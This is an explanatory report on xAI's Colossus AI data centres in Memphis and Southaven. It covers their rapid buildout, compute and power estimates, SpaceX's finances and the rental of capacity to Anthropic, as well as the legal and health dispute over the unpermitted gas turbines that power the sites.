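# Elon Musk's Colossus supercomputer and xAI's race for compute

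## How Colossus was built and enlarged

Colossus is a group of AI data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI began building it in 2024 to train and run its AI models. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in South Memphis. Colossus 2, several times larger, is in the Whitehaven area and extends across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of such sites, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre it knew of by both electrical power and computing speed.

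Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. xAI took over Musk's social network X on 28 March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Both takeover dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its public share sale. SpaceX paid mostly in stock, at prices that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, as The Decoder reported in *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The AI business has since been called SpaceXAI.

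Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the running of the finished model each time someone uses it. Both run mainly on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Colossus uses Nvidia's GPUs, at first the H100 and H200 and later the faster GB200 and GB300. Because these chips differ in speed, Epoch AI expresses a site's computing capacity, or compute, in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines this figure as the chips' combined peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, divided by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the peak speed of one H100. A GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s. IT power is the electricity, in megawatts (MW), that a site's computers can draw. It excludes cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 50 per cent.

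### The first 122 days

The first estimates Musk heard for building a new data centre were 18 to 24 months. xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* gives only the 24-month figure and compares it with the four months the company needed. xAI saved much of that time by looking for an empty factory, so that it didn't have to build a shell. It considered seven or eight other sites before Musk chose Memphis in about a week. The factory there was a former Electrolux plant that had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. xAI rented it from Phoenix Investors, a property firm that had bought the vacant 785,000-square-foot (about 73,000-square-metre) building for $35 million in December 2023. A nearby wastewater plant could supply cooling water, and a 1.1-gigawatt gas-fired power station stood across the street.

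Accounts differ on when xAI made the choice. Some put it in March 2024, while Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, puts it in June, when the public learned of it. The physical evidence favours the earlier date. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, filings and company statements, dates the start of construction, a new road on the site, to 24 April.

Colossus is built from standard parts in unusually large numbers. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, describes four halls with 25,000 H100s in each. Each server holds eight GPUs, and Supermicro and Dell each supplied about half of the racks. GPUs that train a model together must keep exchanging intermediate results, so every GPU has its own 400-gigabit network card. Nvidia's Ethernet switches connect the cards, probably in a three-layer tree. Lockwood also reports a rumour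 that xAI did not design the four halls to run as a single system. But a year after the launch, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described the enlarged Colossus 1 as the largest "single-coherent cluster" in full operation.

xAI next had to deal with the heat. A Supermicro rack holds eight servers, or 64 GPUs, and draws roughly 80 to 90 kilowatts. An ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts per rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI therefore cooled the Supermicro racks mostly with liquid. Cold plates sit on the chips, a unit at the bottom of the rack circulates the coolant, and a heat exchanger in the rear door removes the heat that the plates miss.

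The computers' power draw also rises and falls abruptly, because thousands of GPUs calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. xAI put Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, between the computers and their power supply to smooth those swings.

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought all 100,000 H100s online over the weekend and wrote, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." Counting back from that weekend gives a start at the beginning of May, about a week after Epoch AI's first sign of work. The 122 days therefore cover converting the factory and installing the computers, but not searching for a site or the years somebody else had spent constructing the building. This makes the comparison with 18 to 24 months a little unfair, though four months is still very fast for the conversion alone.

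The other famous number, 19 days, is the time between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training, according to Nvidia, which Lockwood cites. Installing all 100,000 GPUs took longer than that, contrary to a popular retelling. *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Musk first switched the cluster on in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 H100s, one hall's worth, were in operation on 11 August, and 100,000 on 2 September. A July start date for Colossus therefore refers to the first racks, and a September date to the full first phase.

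### Power set the pace

In July 2024 the factory's grid connection supplied about 8 MW. Epoch AI puts the IT power of 100,000 H100s at 139 MW, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip, so 8 MW could run fewer than 6,000 of them, even with no power used for cooling. The local substation could deliver at most 50 MW, enough for perhaps 36,000. xAI asked for 150 MW in total, which required action by both the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, and Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility that distributes TVA's electricity.

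xAI did not wait for them. It parked portable gas-burning generators on the site, connected them to a 16-inch gas main and started training on their output, a decision that led to the long dispute over permits and pollution. TVA's board approved the supply on 7 November 2024, as Camacho (2024) reported in *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’*. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*, the approval would allow all 100,000 GPUs to run at once. If that is right, the machine that Musk declared online in September could not yet run at full load.

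Even after approval, the new 150 MW substation did not go live until May 2025, by which time xAI also had 150 MW of Megapacks on the site as a backup. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* mentions plans for another substation that autumn, to bring the grid supply to 300 MW. Epoch AI's images from September 2025 show a substation that looked finished but had no visible connection to the building; by February 2026 the cables were in place. The utilities took about ten months from the summer of 2024 to provide the first 150 MW, and in that time xAI built Colossus and doubled its size.

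In his September post, Musk had promised to double Colossus to 200,000 GPUs "in a few months", including 50,000 of the newer H200s. xAI's supporters say this step took 92 days, which would mean it was finished at the start of December 2024. Epoch AI dates it to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". The earlier date may be when the chips were in the building, and the later one when they were in use. Hetzner described the H200 as roughly twice as powerful as the H100, but Epoch AI counts the two as equal in peak speed, so it rates the 200,000 chips as 200,000 H100-equivalents. Another 30,000 GB200 GPUs followed in July 2025 and raised Colossus 1 to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW. It has stayed at that level except for a dip that autumn, when xAI was replacing the cooling equipment.

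The utilities learned of xAI's plans late. In January 2025, when Musk was already talking about a million GPUs, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowan, told Fortune (2025) that xAI had given him no formal details of the expansion or its location. "They're not ready for us to study it," he said.

### Colossus 2

The location became public in March 2025, when a company affiliated with xAI paid almost $80 million for land on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, with a building of about a million square feet. xAI reused the method that had worked in South Memphis, taking over an existing building and generating power locally. The site is next to another TVA gas plant, with a capacity of 802 MW, but xAI again brought its own turbines and placed them just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have done so because approval would come faster there.

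Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the work from one satellite image to the next. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025. By 8 September 121 chillers stood outside, enough to cool about 200 MW of computers, and on 19 October the turbines looked connected. That makes just under eight months from the first clearing of land beside the existing building to a first cluster with nearly three times the compute of the original Colossus 1. The later steps, with the newest figure from Epoch AI's database as it stood at the end of November 2026, were these:

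| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Growth since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | – |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | 2.1-fold in 169 days |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1.9-fold in 70 days |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.3-fold in about 5½ months |

Colossus 2's IT power grew 5.2-fold in just over 13 months, doubling about every five and a half months. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so Colossus 2 has grown faster than the frontier. The site gained 456 MW in the ten weeks to mid-June, but only 300 MW in the more than five months that followed.

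Epoch AI's analysts estimate IT power, the power used by the computers, from cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat and the coolers stand outdoors where satellites can photograph them. The analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area. They have used the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given size removes. They multiply this by the number of units, then divide by a factor that accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

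The power estimate depends heavily on identifying the type of cooler correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the formula gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. In principle, a cooler's real capacity can be half or double what the model gives. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, its model's figures were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. The group estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

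When the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI prefers a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and adds 14 per cent for networking and other computing equipment. It used this method for Colossus 2. SpaceX's registration statement lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and a further phase of at least 220,000 GB300s with more than 400 MW. The running totals are 210, 430 and 830 MW. Adding 14 per cent gives 239, 490 and 946 MW, which are the first three values in the table.

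The table's first three sizes are SpaceX's own, so it is less independent of the company than it looks. Epoch AI established from the images when each phase was physically in place and checked that the site could support it. The check for June came out slightly below the headline figure, with enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. The figure of 1,246 MW goes beyond the phases that Epoch AI quotes from the filing, so it must rest on other evidence and warrants the wider margin of error. A factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW.

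All these figures are capacities. Epoch AI notes that data centres use on average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the computers of Colossus 2 would draw about 750 to 1,000 MW.

As Colossus has grown, its electricity supply has changed. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 Megapacks in a July 2026 satellite image, and executives of the company and the utility have called the installation the largest battery in the country. SpaceXAI, since renamed SpaceXSI, also asked TVA to supply the campus directly, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. On 30 November 2026, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the company and TVA had made a connection that includes the battery system.

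### Announcements and estimates

Musk promised early on that Colossus 2 "will be the first Gigawatt AI training supercluster", in a post quoted in 512 Pixels's *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power*. For comparison, MLGW's record demand from all its customers combined is about 3.5 gigawatts. On 30 December 2025, Musk announced the purchase of a third building, which would bring the complex to almost 2 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI’s ‘Colossus’ data center* (2025). In January 2026, he declared Colossus 2 operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April, Teslarati reported.

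Colossus 2 was far below a gigawatt that month. Epoch AI's analysts replied that the site had too little cooling to run the advertised 550,000 GPUs at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* puts the cooling then in place at 350 MW, and Epoch AI's timeline lists 239 MW of IT power for the same weeks. Even with cooling and everything else on the site included, the total would be about 335 MW, or 1.4 times the IT power.

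On the same generous definition, Colossus 2 probably passed one gigawatt by June 2026, five months after Musk's announcement and close to the May date that Epoch AI had predicted. Counting IT power alone, Epoch AI estimated that it passed a gigawatt only in November, and it was not the first site to do so. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Colossus 2 took the lead later that month, by a margin well within the error of the estimates. The site had been due to reach 1.5 gigawatts in April 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for that month was 490 MW, and in August the group expected it to reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, ten months late.

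Whether xAI met its goal of a million GPUs is harder to judge. On its page, xAI said it planned to have them "by 2026" at "this facility". By November 2026, the two sites together had the equivalent of about 1.75 million H100s, but probably fewer than a million actual chips. If the newest chips at Colossus 2 are as fast as the earlier ones there, its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 580,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 adds 230,000, for a total of about 810,000.

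xAI has tended to reach, or come close to, the sizes Musk announced, but several months after the dates he gave. His latest announcement is harder to fit to that pattern. On 6 December 2026 he said that capacity would roughly double in about 30 days. If he meant the IT power of Colossus 2, it would reach about 2,500 MW in early January 2027, some 60 per cent more than Epoch AI projects for the completed site. The fastest doubling so far took 70 days, ending in mid-June.

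## Why Musk wants the most compute, and who uses it

Musk believes the company that adds compute fastest will win in AI, and he held that view before xAI had its own data centre. In 2024, when xAI was thought to be renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle, he told investors he wanted a "gigafactory of compute" with 100,000 H100s by the autumn of 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk wants 100,000 H100 GPUs for an xAI supercomputer*. Colossus 1 beat that deadline by about a year.

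In 2025 Musk set a goal of 50 million H100-equivalents "online within 5 years", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*. Barchart's *Elon Musk predicts xAI alone will buy billions of AI chips* reported that he later wrote that the number still seemed about right and added, "Eventually, billions". By late December 2025 he predicted that xAI would own more AI compute than everyone else combined within five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else*.

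The two Colossus sites had about 1.75 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, or 3.5 per cent of the 50 million. To reach 50 million during 2030, SpaceXAI would have to double its compute every nine or ten months, which is slower than Colossus 2 has grown so far. Newer chips should need less power, but with chips as efficient as those now at Colossus 2, the computers would draw about 42 gigawatts, twelve times the record demand of all MLGW customers in Memphis.

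### The argument for building fastest

SpaceX made its case for more compute at length in its June 2026 prospectus, starting with the claim that more compute gives better AI. It wrote that "compute is directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" for complex reasoning and for work that a model does by itself over many steps. Its main evidence is the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which give better answers when they can calculate for longer before replying.

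The prospectus adds an economic argument about tokens, the small units of text or images that a model reads and produces. A company that produces tokens cheaply can afford to train larger models more often, let them reason for longer and serve more users. Better models then attract more users. SpaceX divides the cost of a token among the model, the computing hardware and the energy, and expects an advantage in hardware and energy but does not claim one in the model.

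SpaceX then argues that the main limits on AI are physical: chip manufacturing, data centres and power generation. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, compared with 122 for Colossus 1. The 91 days must leave out much of the preparation, since land clearing had begun nearly eight months earlier. If construction and power are the bottleneck, the fastest builder will be using the newest chips while its competitors are still waiting for a grid connection.

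Musk thinks his company is the fastest because it employs rocket engineers. On SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August 2026, he compared their work on data centres to the New York Yankees playing a Little League team (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*).

But on the same call, according to the transcript SpaceX (2026) published, Musk said that the limiting factor was now memory chips, whose output was growing by about 20 per cent a year while demand grew by 200 per cent or more. Faster construction cannot remove that limit, because a company with spare power and cooling can still grow only as fast as its suppliers deliver chips. Musk was counting on "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. SpaceX's long-term remedy is Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, but at the time of the prospectus the partners had not yet agreed on a timetable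 or budget for any specific project.

### What the buildout costs

xAI's capital spending on AI was $0.5 billion in 2023 and $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Bavto (2026). It has since risen much further. The revenue in this table includes subscriptions and advertising on the social network X, because SpaceX reports X as part of its AI business:

| Period | AI capital spending | AI revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
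| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | about $16.5 billion | $7.6 billion |

*SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, puts total spending up to the end of September at $58.8 billion. The last spending figure is that total minus the other spending figures. The last revenue figure comes from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

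In 2025 SpaceX's AI business spent four dollars on buildings and equipment for each dollar it took in, and it made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 the ratio was more than nine to one. By the third quarter spending was still rising, but the ratio had fallen to about two to one because the company had started to rent out its computers.

### Renting to a competitor

In May 2026 SpaceX signed agreements that give Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, access to computing capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's filing, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was phased in. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

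The payments would total almost $44 billion from July 2026 to the end of the term, but because of the 90-day exit, only about $3.75 billion is secure at any time. Musk has called the deal a 180-day lease, which matches neither the three-year term nor the notice period. SpaceX may not be counting on the full three years. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026) put all the new cloud agreements of the second quarter at $14.1 billion, about a third of what Anthropic alone would pay over the term.

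Google is also a customer. In August SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that previously announced deals with Google and Anthropic would begin to ramp up later that quarter or in October. He also reported new contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October, but did not name the customers.

SpaceX has bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The purchase was still awaiting regulatory approval in early August and had closed by 20 October. SpaceX paid in shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Musk had said that the new computing capacity would benefit Cursor as well as Grok.

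Within months, rental income made up well over half of SpaceX's AI revenue, with cloud agreements bringing in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. If Anthropic paid its full fee from July, it supplied about half of AI revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.8 billion that quarter, its first since it went public.

Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's largest customers and one of its main competitors. The rent it pays helps fund the machines that train Grok, and the capacity it rents helps it improve and sell Claude. Either Musk or Anthropic could end the arrangement at three months' notice, which would cost Anthropic the capacity and SpaceX a large amount of revenue.

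SpaceX's filing placed the training of Grok 5, the next major version, at Colossus 2. The closest thing to a figure for Grok's share of the machines is Musk's forecast to an analyst in August that the share would fall over time, with "maybe 10%" of the company's compute going to training Grok. Running Grok for its users would take additional compute. Ten per cent of the company's compute in November 2026 would have been about 175,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole of Colossus 1 had in its first phase.

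### Does more compute bring a lead?

xAI's early progress supports Musk's argument. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, and SpaceX states that Grok reached the level of the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions, within two years, faster than other developers. That is a single benchmark, chosen by the company. A latecomer can also learn from methods that its predecessors had to discover, so compute need not be the whole explanation.

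The current ranking of models supports the argument less well. In early December 2026 SpaceXAI had the largest known AI data centre, but the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Musk told investors in August that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 had been "a shock to the system" about ten months earlier, in the autumn of 2025. At that time, Colossus 1 was reportedly the largest single cluster in full operation.

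This comparison is limited because the company with the largest single site doesn't necessarily have the most compute. Anthropic, for example, also has the site that Amazon built for it in New Carlisle.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more direct evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than additional computing to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

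A company doesn't need the largest data centre in the world to train a model of that kind once. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, Colossus's original 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Colossus 2, at its November 2026 size, would take about two days.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because researchers find better methods by running many experiments, most of which never become a product. Serving customers requires even more computers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its research, but its willingness to pay Musk $1.25 billion a month is good evidence that it needs the capacity.

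Musk accepts part of Kaplan's point. He said in August that intelligence per watt was rising rapidly and that even an H100 might one day run an AI comparable to a human engineer. He concludes that every watt will become more valuable. That is a good reason to own data centres, but it doesn't give Grok an advantage, because a competitor with better methods also gets more out of each watt, including the watts it rents from Musk.

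So compute looks necessary to compete at the frontier, but there is little evidence so far that whoever has the most will lead. Grok 5 should be a better test of this than earlier versions, because SpaceX has been training it at Colossus 2. Musk said in August that it should be out before the end of 2026.

### Ten gigawatts in a year

Musk's plans have grown since the renting began. In August he expected SpaceX to have closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 by the end of 2027. On the next earnings call, on 20 October, he said he was "highly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts during 2027 and would be surprised if the total was below 13 at the end of that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

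These figures refer to what SpaceX calls nameplate compute, the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each draws with its supporting equipment. Like Epoch AI's measure of IT power, it leaves out cooling. The two measures are fairly close. For the end of June, SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to about 1.3.

SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of December. Reaching 13 by the end of 2027 would take a four- to fivefold increase in a year, compared with less than threefold in the year to September. The absolute amounts are harder to believe, because SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026 and would have to average 2.5 a quarter throughout 2027.

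Chips may be the tightest constraint. SpaceX said in October that it was bringing roughly 200,000 GB300s online each month. Cape Fear Advisors assume that each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so adding 10 gigawatts in a year would require 5 to 7 million chips, two to three times SpaceX's October rate. The newsletter estimates that the purchases would equal 29 to 58 per cent of Nvidia's current revenue, compared with 16 per cent for Nvidia's largest direct customer now.

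Musk has at least planned for delays in getting power. He told analysts in August that SpaceX was pursuing projects to provide 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, and that he expected about 15 after allowing for a quarter of them to run late. GPUs cost much more than the equipment around them, so it makes sense to have power ready before the chips arrive.

Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The lower figure comes from SpaceX's spending guidance for the last quarter of 2026. The higher one is all AI capital spending so far divided by the capacity in operation, which overstates the cost because some of the money went into unfinished sites. At the lower figure, reaching 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, after its share sale. Gerut reports that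 before the October call, analysts expected the whole company's capital spending to reach $197 billion only in 2028. They expected its debt to rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

SpaceX expects customers to cover much of this. Johnsen said in August that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year, but the average results don't show that yet. In the third quarter, AI revenue ran at about $30 billion a year on 1.4 to 1.7 gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $18 to $22 billion per gigawatt. At Cape Fear Advisors' costs, a gigawatt would take one to two years to earn back its price, before running costs. New contracts may pay better than the average. Musk guessed that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would earn $30 to $50 per watt, but he didn't say over what period. If SpaceX needs rent to finance the expansion, the 90-day exit in Anthropic's contract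 is a serious risk.

### Data centres in orbit

Musk's long-term answer to the shortage of power on Earth is to put the computers on satellites. According to SpaceX, solar panels in an orbit with almost constant sunlight can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. The satellites would radiate their heat into space and send their results to Earth through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. SpaceX intends inference to be one of the satellites' main uses.

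The prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for the first of these satellites. Two months later Musk said that launches would begin in 2027.

SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, but the weight of the satellites makes this difficult. At 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, it would have to lift a million tonnes a year. Its Falcon rockets now carry about 2,500 tonnes a year. If they carried only AI satellites of that design, they would add 250 megawatts a year, a fifth of the IT power of Colossus 2. The plan therefore depends on Starship, a much larger reusable rocket that was still in test flights in August 2026. It also needs approval from the US Federal Communications Commission. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reported on 1 November that the commission had opened public comment on a proposal for up to a million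 satellites but had not authorised SpaceX to operate them. The 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 would all be on the ground.

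## The dispute over gas turbines and permits

Both Colossus sites started up on gas turbines because xAI wanted electricity sooner than the grid could deliver it. A gas turbine burns natural gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. xAI's turbines came on trailers, so the company could install them much faster than it could have built a conventional power station.

The flame is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, or NOx. These gases irritate the lungs and help form ozone, a main ingredient of smog. Some of the NOx also turns into fine particles, which the turbines emit directly as well. Ozone and fine particles aggravate asthma, and the particles also raise the risk of heart attacks and early death. The exhaust also contains carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen.

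Operators can reduce NOx by injecting water to cool the flame. Selective catalytic reduction, which passes the exhaust over a catalyst, works better and often removes more than 90 per cent of it. But it needs a large duct and a tall stack, and takes time to install.

Under the Clean Air Act, a stationary source in an area that meets federal air standards normally needs an air permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The applicant must model the effect on local air and use the best available controls, and the public can comment. Vehicles and other mobile sources come under separate rules. xAI started without permits in both places, arguing that its turbines were portable and temporary.

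### Memphis

Officials in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, relied on a rule that exempts portable turbines if they stay in one place for less than 364 days. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the turbines, counted 35 of them from the air at Colossus 1. Together they had a capacity of 422 MW, and the centre estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year.

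The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines, fewer than half the number in the aerial count, and opponents appealed. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction, according to a court brief by the NAACP (2026), the civil rights organisation that later sued over the turbines in Southaven.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on temporary turbines that weakened the case for exempting them. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the agency ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, so this is one side's reading. Nearly two weeks after the rule, thermal drone footage showed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven.

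### Southaven

xAI had written to Mississippi's environmental regulator on 25 July 2025 to say that it planned to use turbines there and believed it could do so without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, on two conditions: each turbine had to stay on its trailer, and it had to leave within twelve months. The first three arrived on 1 August. These dates come from emails and letters attached to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026).

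The number of turbines then rose so fast that published counts soon went out of date. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gave 57 in June. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 59 for July, based on emails between regulators and the company's consultants. *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (Gaffney) gave the regulators' own July count of 69.

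| Date | Turbines | Basis of the count | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs | – |
| January–April 2026 | 27 | Aerial and satellite photographs | at least 495 MW |
| May 2026 | 33 | NAACP court brief | – |
| June 2026 | 57 | Press report | – |
| July 2026 | 59 without permits | Emails with regulators | – |
| July 2026 | 69 temporary turbines on site | State regulators | about 1,775 MW |

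Most of the differences reflect growth in the number of turbines, but the counts also measure different things. Of the 18 turbines on site at the end of October, thermal images showed at least nine running. The figure of 59 counts turbines without permits across the whole Colossus 2 project, most of them in Southaven, while the figure of 69 counts all the temporary turbines at the Southaven plant. The average capacity per turbine also rose, from about 18 MW in April to 26 MW in July.

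Colossus 2 probably could not use all of that capacity at once. In June it had 946 MW of IT power, which would put its total demand, including cooling and other overhead, at about 1,300 MW at most. The rest may have been a reserve for breakdowns or for the next expansion.

None of the 59 turbines had a federal air permit in July. The only turbines with permits are the 15 in Memphis and a separate set of permanent ones in Southaven, which Mississippi approved in March 2026. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* quotes a letter in which Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves describes the trailer-mounted turbines as a temporary supply until the company has built the permanent ones.

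Even under Mississippi's interpretation of the law, the first three turbines had to be removed by 1 August 2026, and all of the first 27 by about 18 December.

### How much pollution, and how much harm

The emissions figures in the court case are calculations of the most the turbines could release if they ran at full power all year. The law uses the same measure to decide whether a source needs a major permit. For the 27 turbines, the NAACP's expert calculated 1,733 tons of NOx a year, 588 tons of carbon monoxide and 182 tons of fine particles. The complaint also lists about 19 tons of formaldehyde.

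Adding six turbines increased the number of machines by 22 per cent but raised the NOx figure by 45 per cent, to 2,508 tons. Only the 14 smallest turbines had catalytic controls, so each added turbine could emit far more than the average. By November, the alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

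The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the 11-county Memphis area, where the next largest emitted 743 tons in the latest reporting year. The claim is probably right, although it compares the turbines' maximum emissions with the other plant's actual emissions. The 33 turbines would have matched the other plant at only about 30 per cent of full output, and a data centre runs day and night.

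The company's own modelling predicted that pollution from the permanent turbines, which should emit about 425 tons of NOx a year, would exceed the "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometres away. Regulators use those levels to decide whether a project needs closer study, so exceeding them does not by itself show that anyone will fall ill. The temporary turbines could emit about six times as much NOx as the permanent ones, even at the number counted in May.

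There is much less data on the air itself. The city of Memphis commissioned tests near Colossus 1 in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests left out ozone, which is already a problem in the area. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, later reported that peak nitrogen dioxide levels close to the site were 79 per cent higher than before xAI arrived. Both results could be correct, because a pollutant can rise sharply and still remain within legal limits. A rise in peak levels is also a poor guide to residents' exposure over a whole year.

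For several years, air monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, have recorded ozone above the federal standard. The number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County has been rising since 2019, long before the turbines arrived. The turbines add NOx to air that was already poor, which makes their contribution more worrying but also harder to separate from that of other sources. Nobody has yet shown how many illnesses the turbines have caused, if any. The case for harm rests on their likely emissions and on the known effects of these pollutants elsewhere.

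### Neighbours and supporters

Residents can more easily trace noise to the plant. The nearest homes are about half a mile away. Gaffney describes a drone like an aeroplane that takes off and never leaves, and says a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce it. Taylor Logsdon, who bought her house about eleven years ago, told Gaffney that her children could not sleep and the family could not afford to move. An NAACP member who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night.

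In June 2026 residents filed a proposed class action over the noise and its effect on their home values, as reported in Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The residents allege nuisance, negligence and emotional distress, so their case doesn't depend on whether the turbines needed air permits. The companies asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, calling the legal theories behind them flawed.

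Residents also have reason to complain about secrecy. Black fabric covers the fence around the plant, and in January the company publicly acknowledged 27 turbines, less than half the number in the July emails. If the company had applied for a permit first, the public could have seen and commented on the plans before the turbines arrived.

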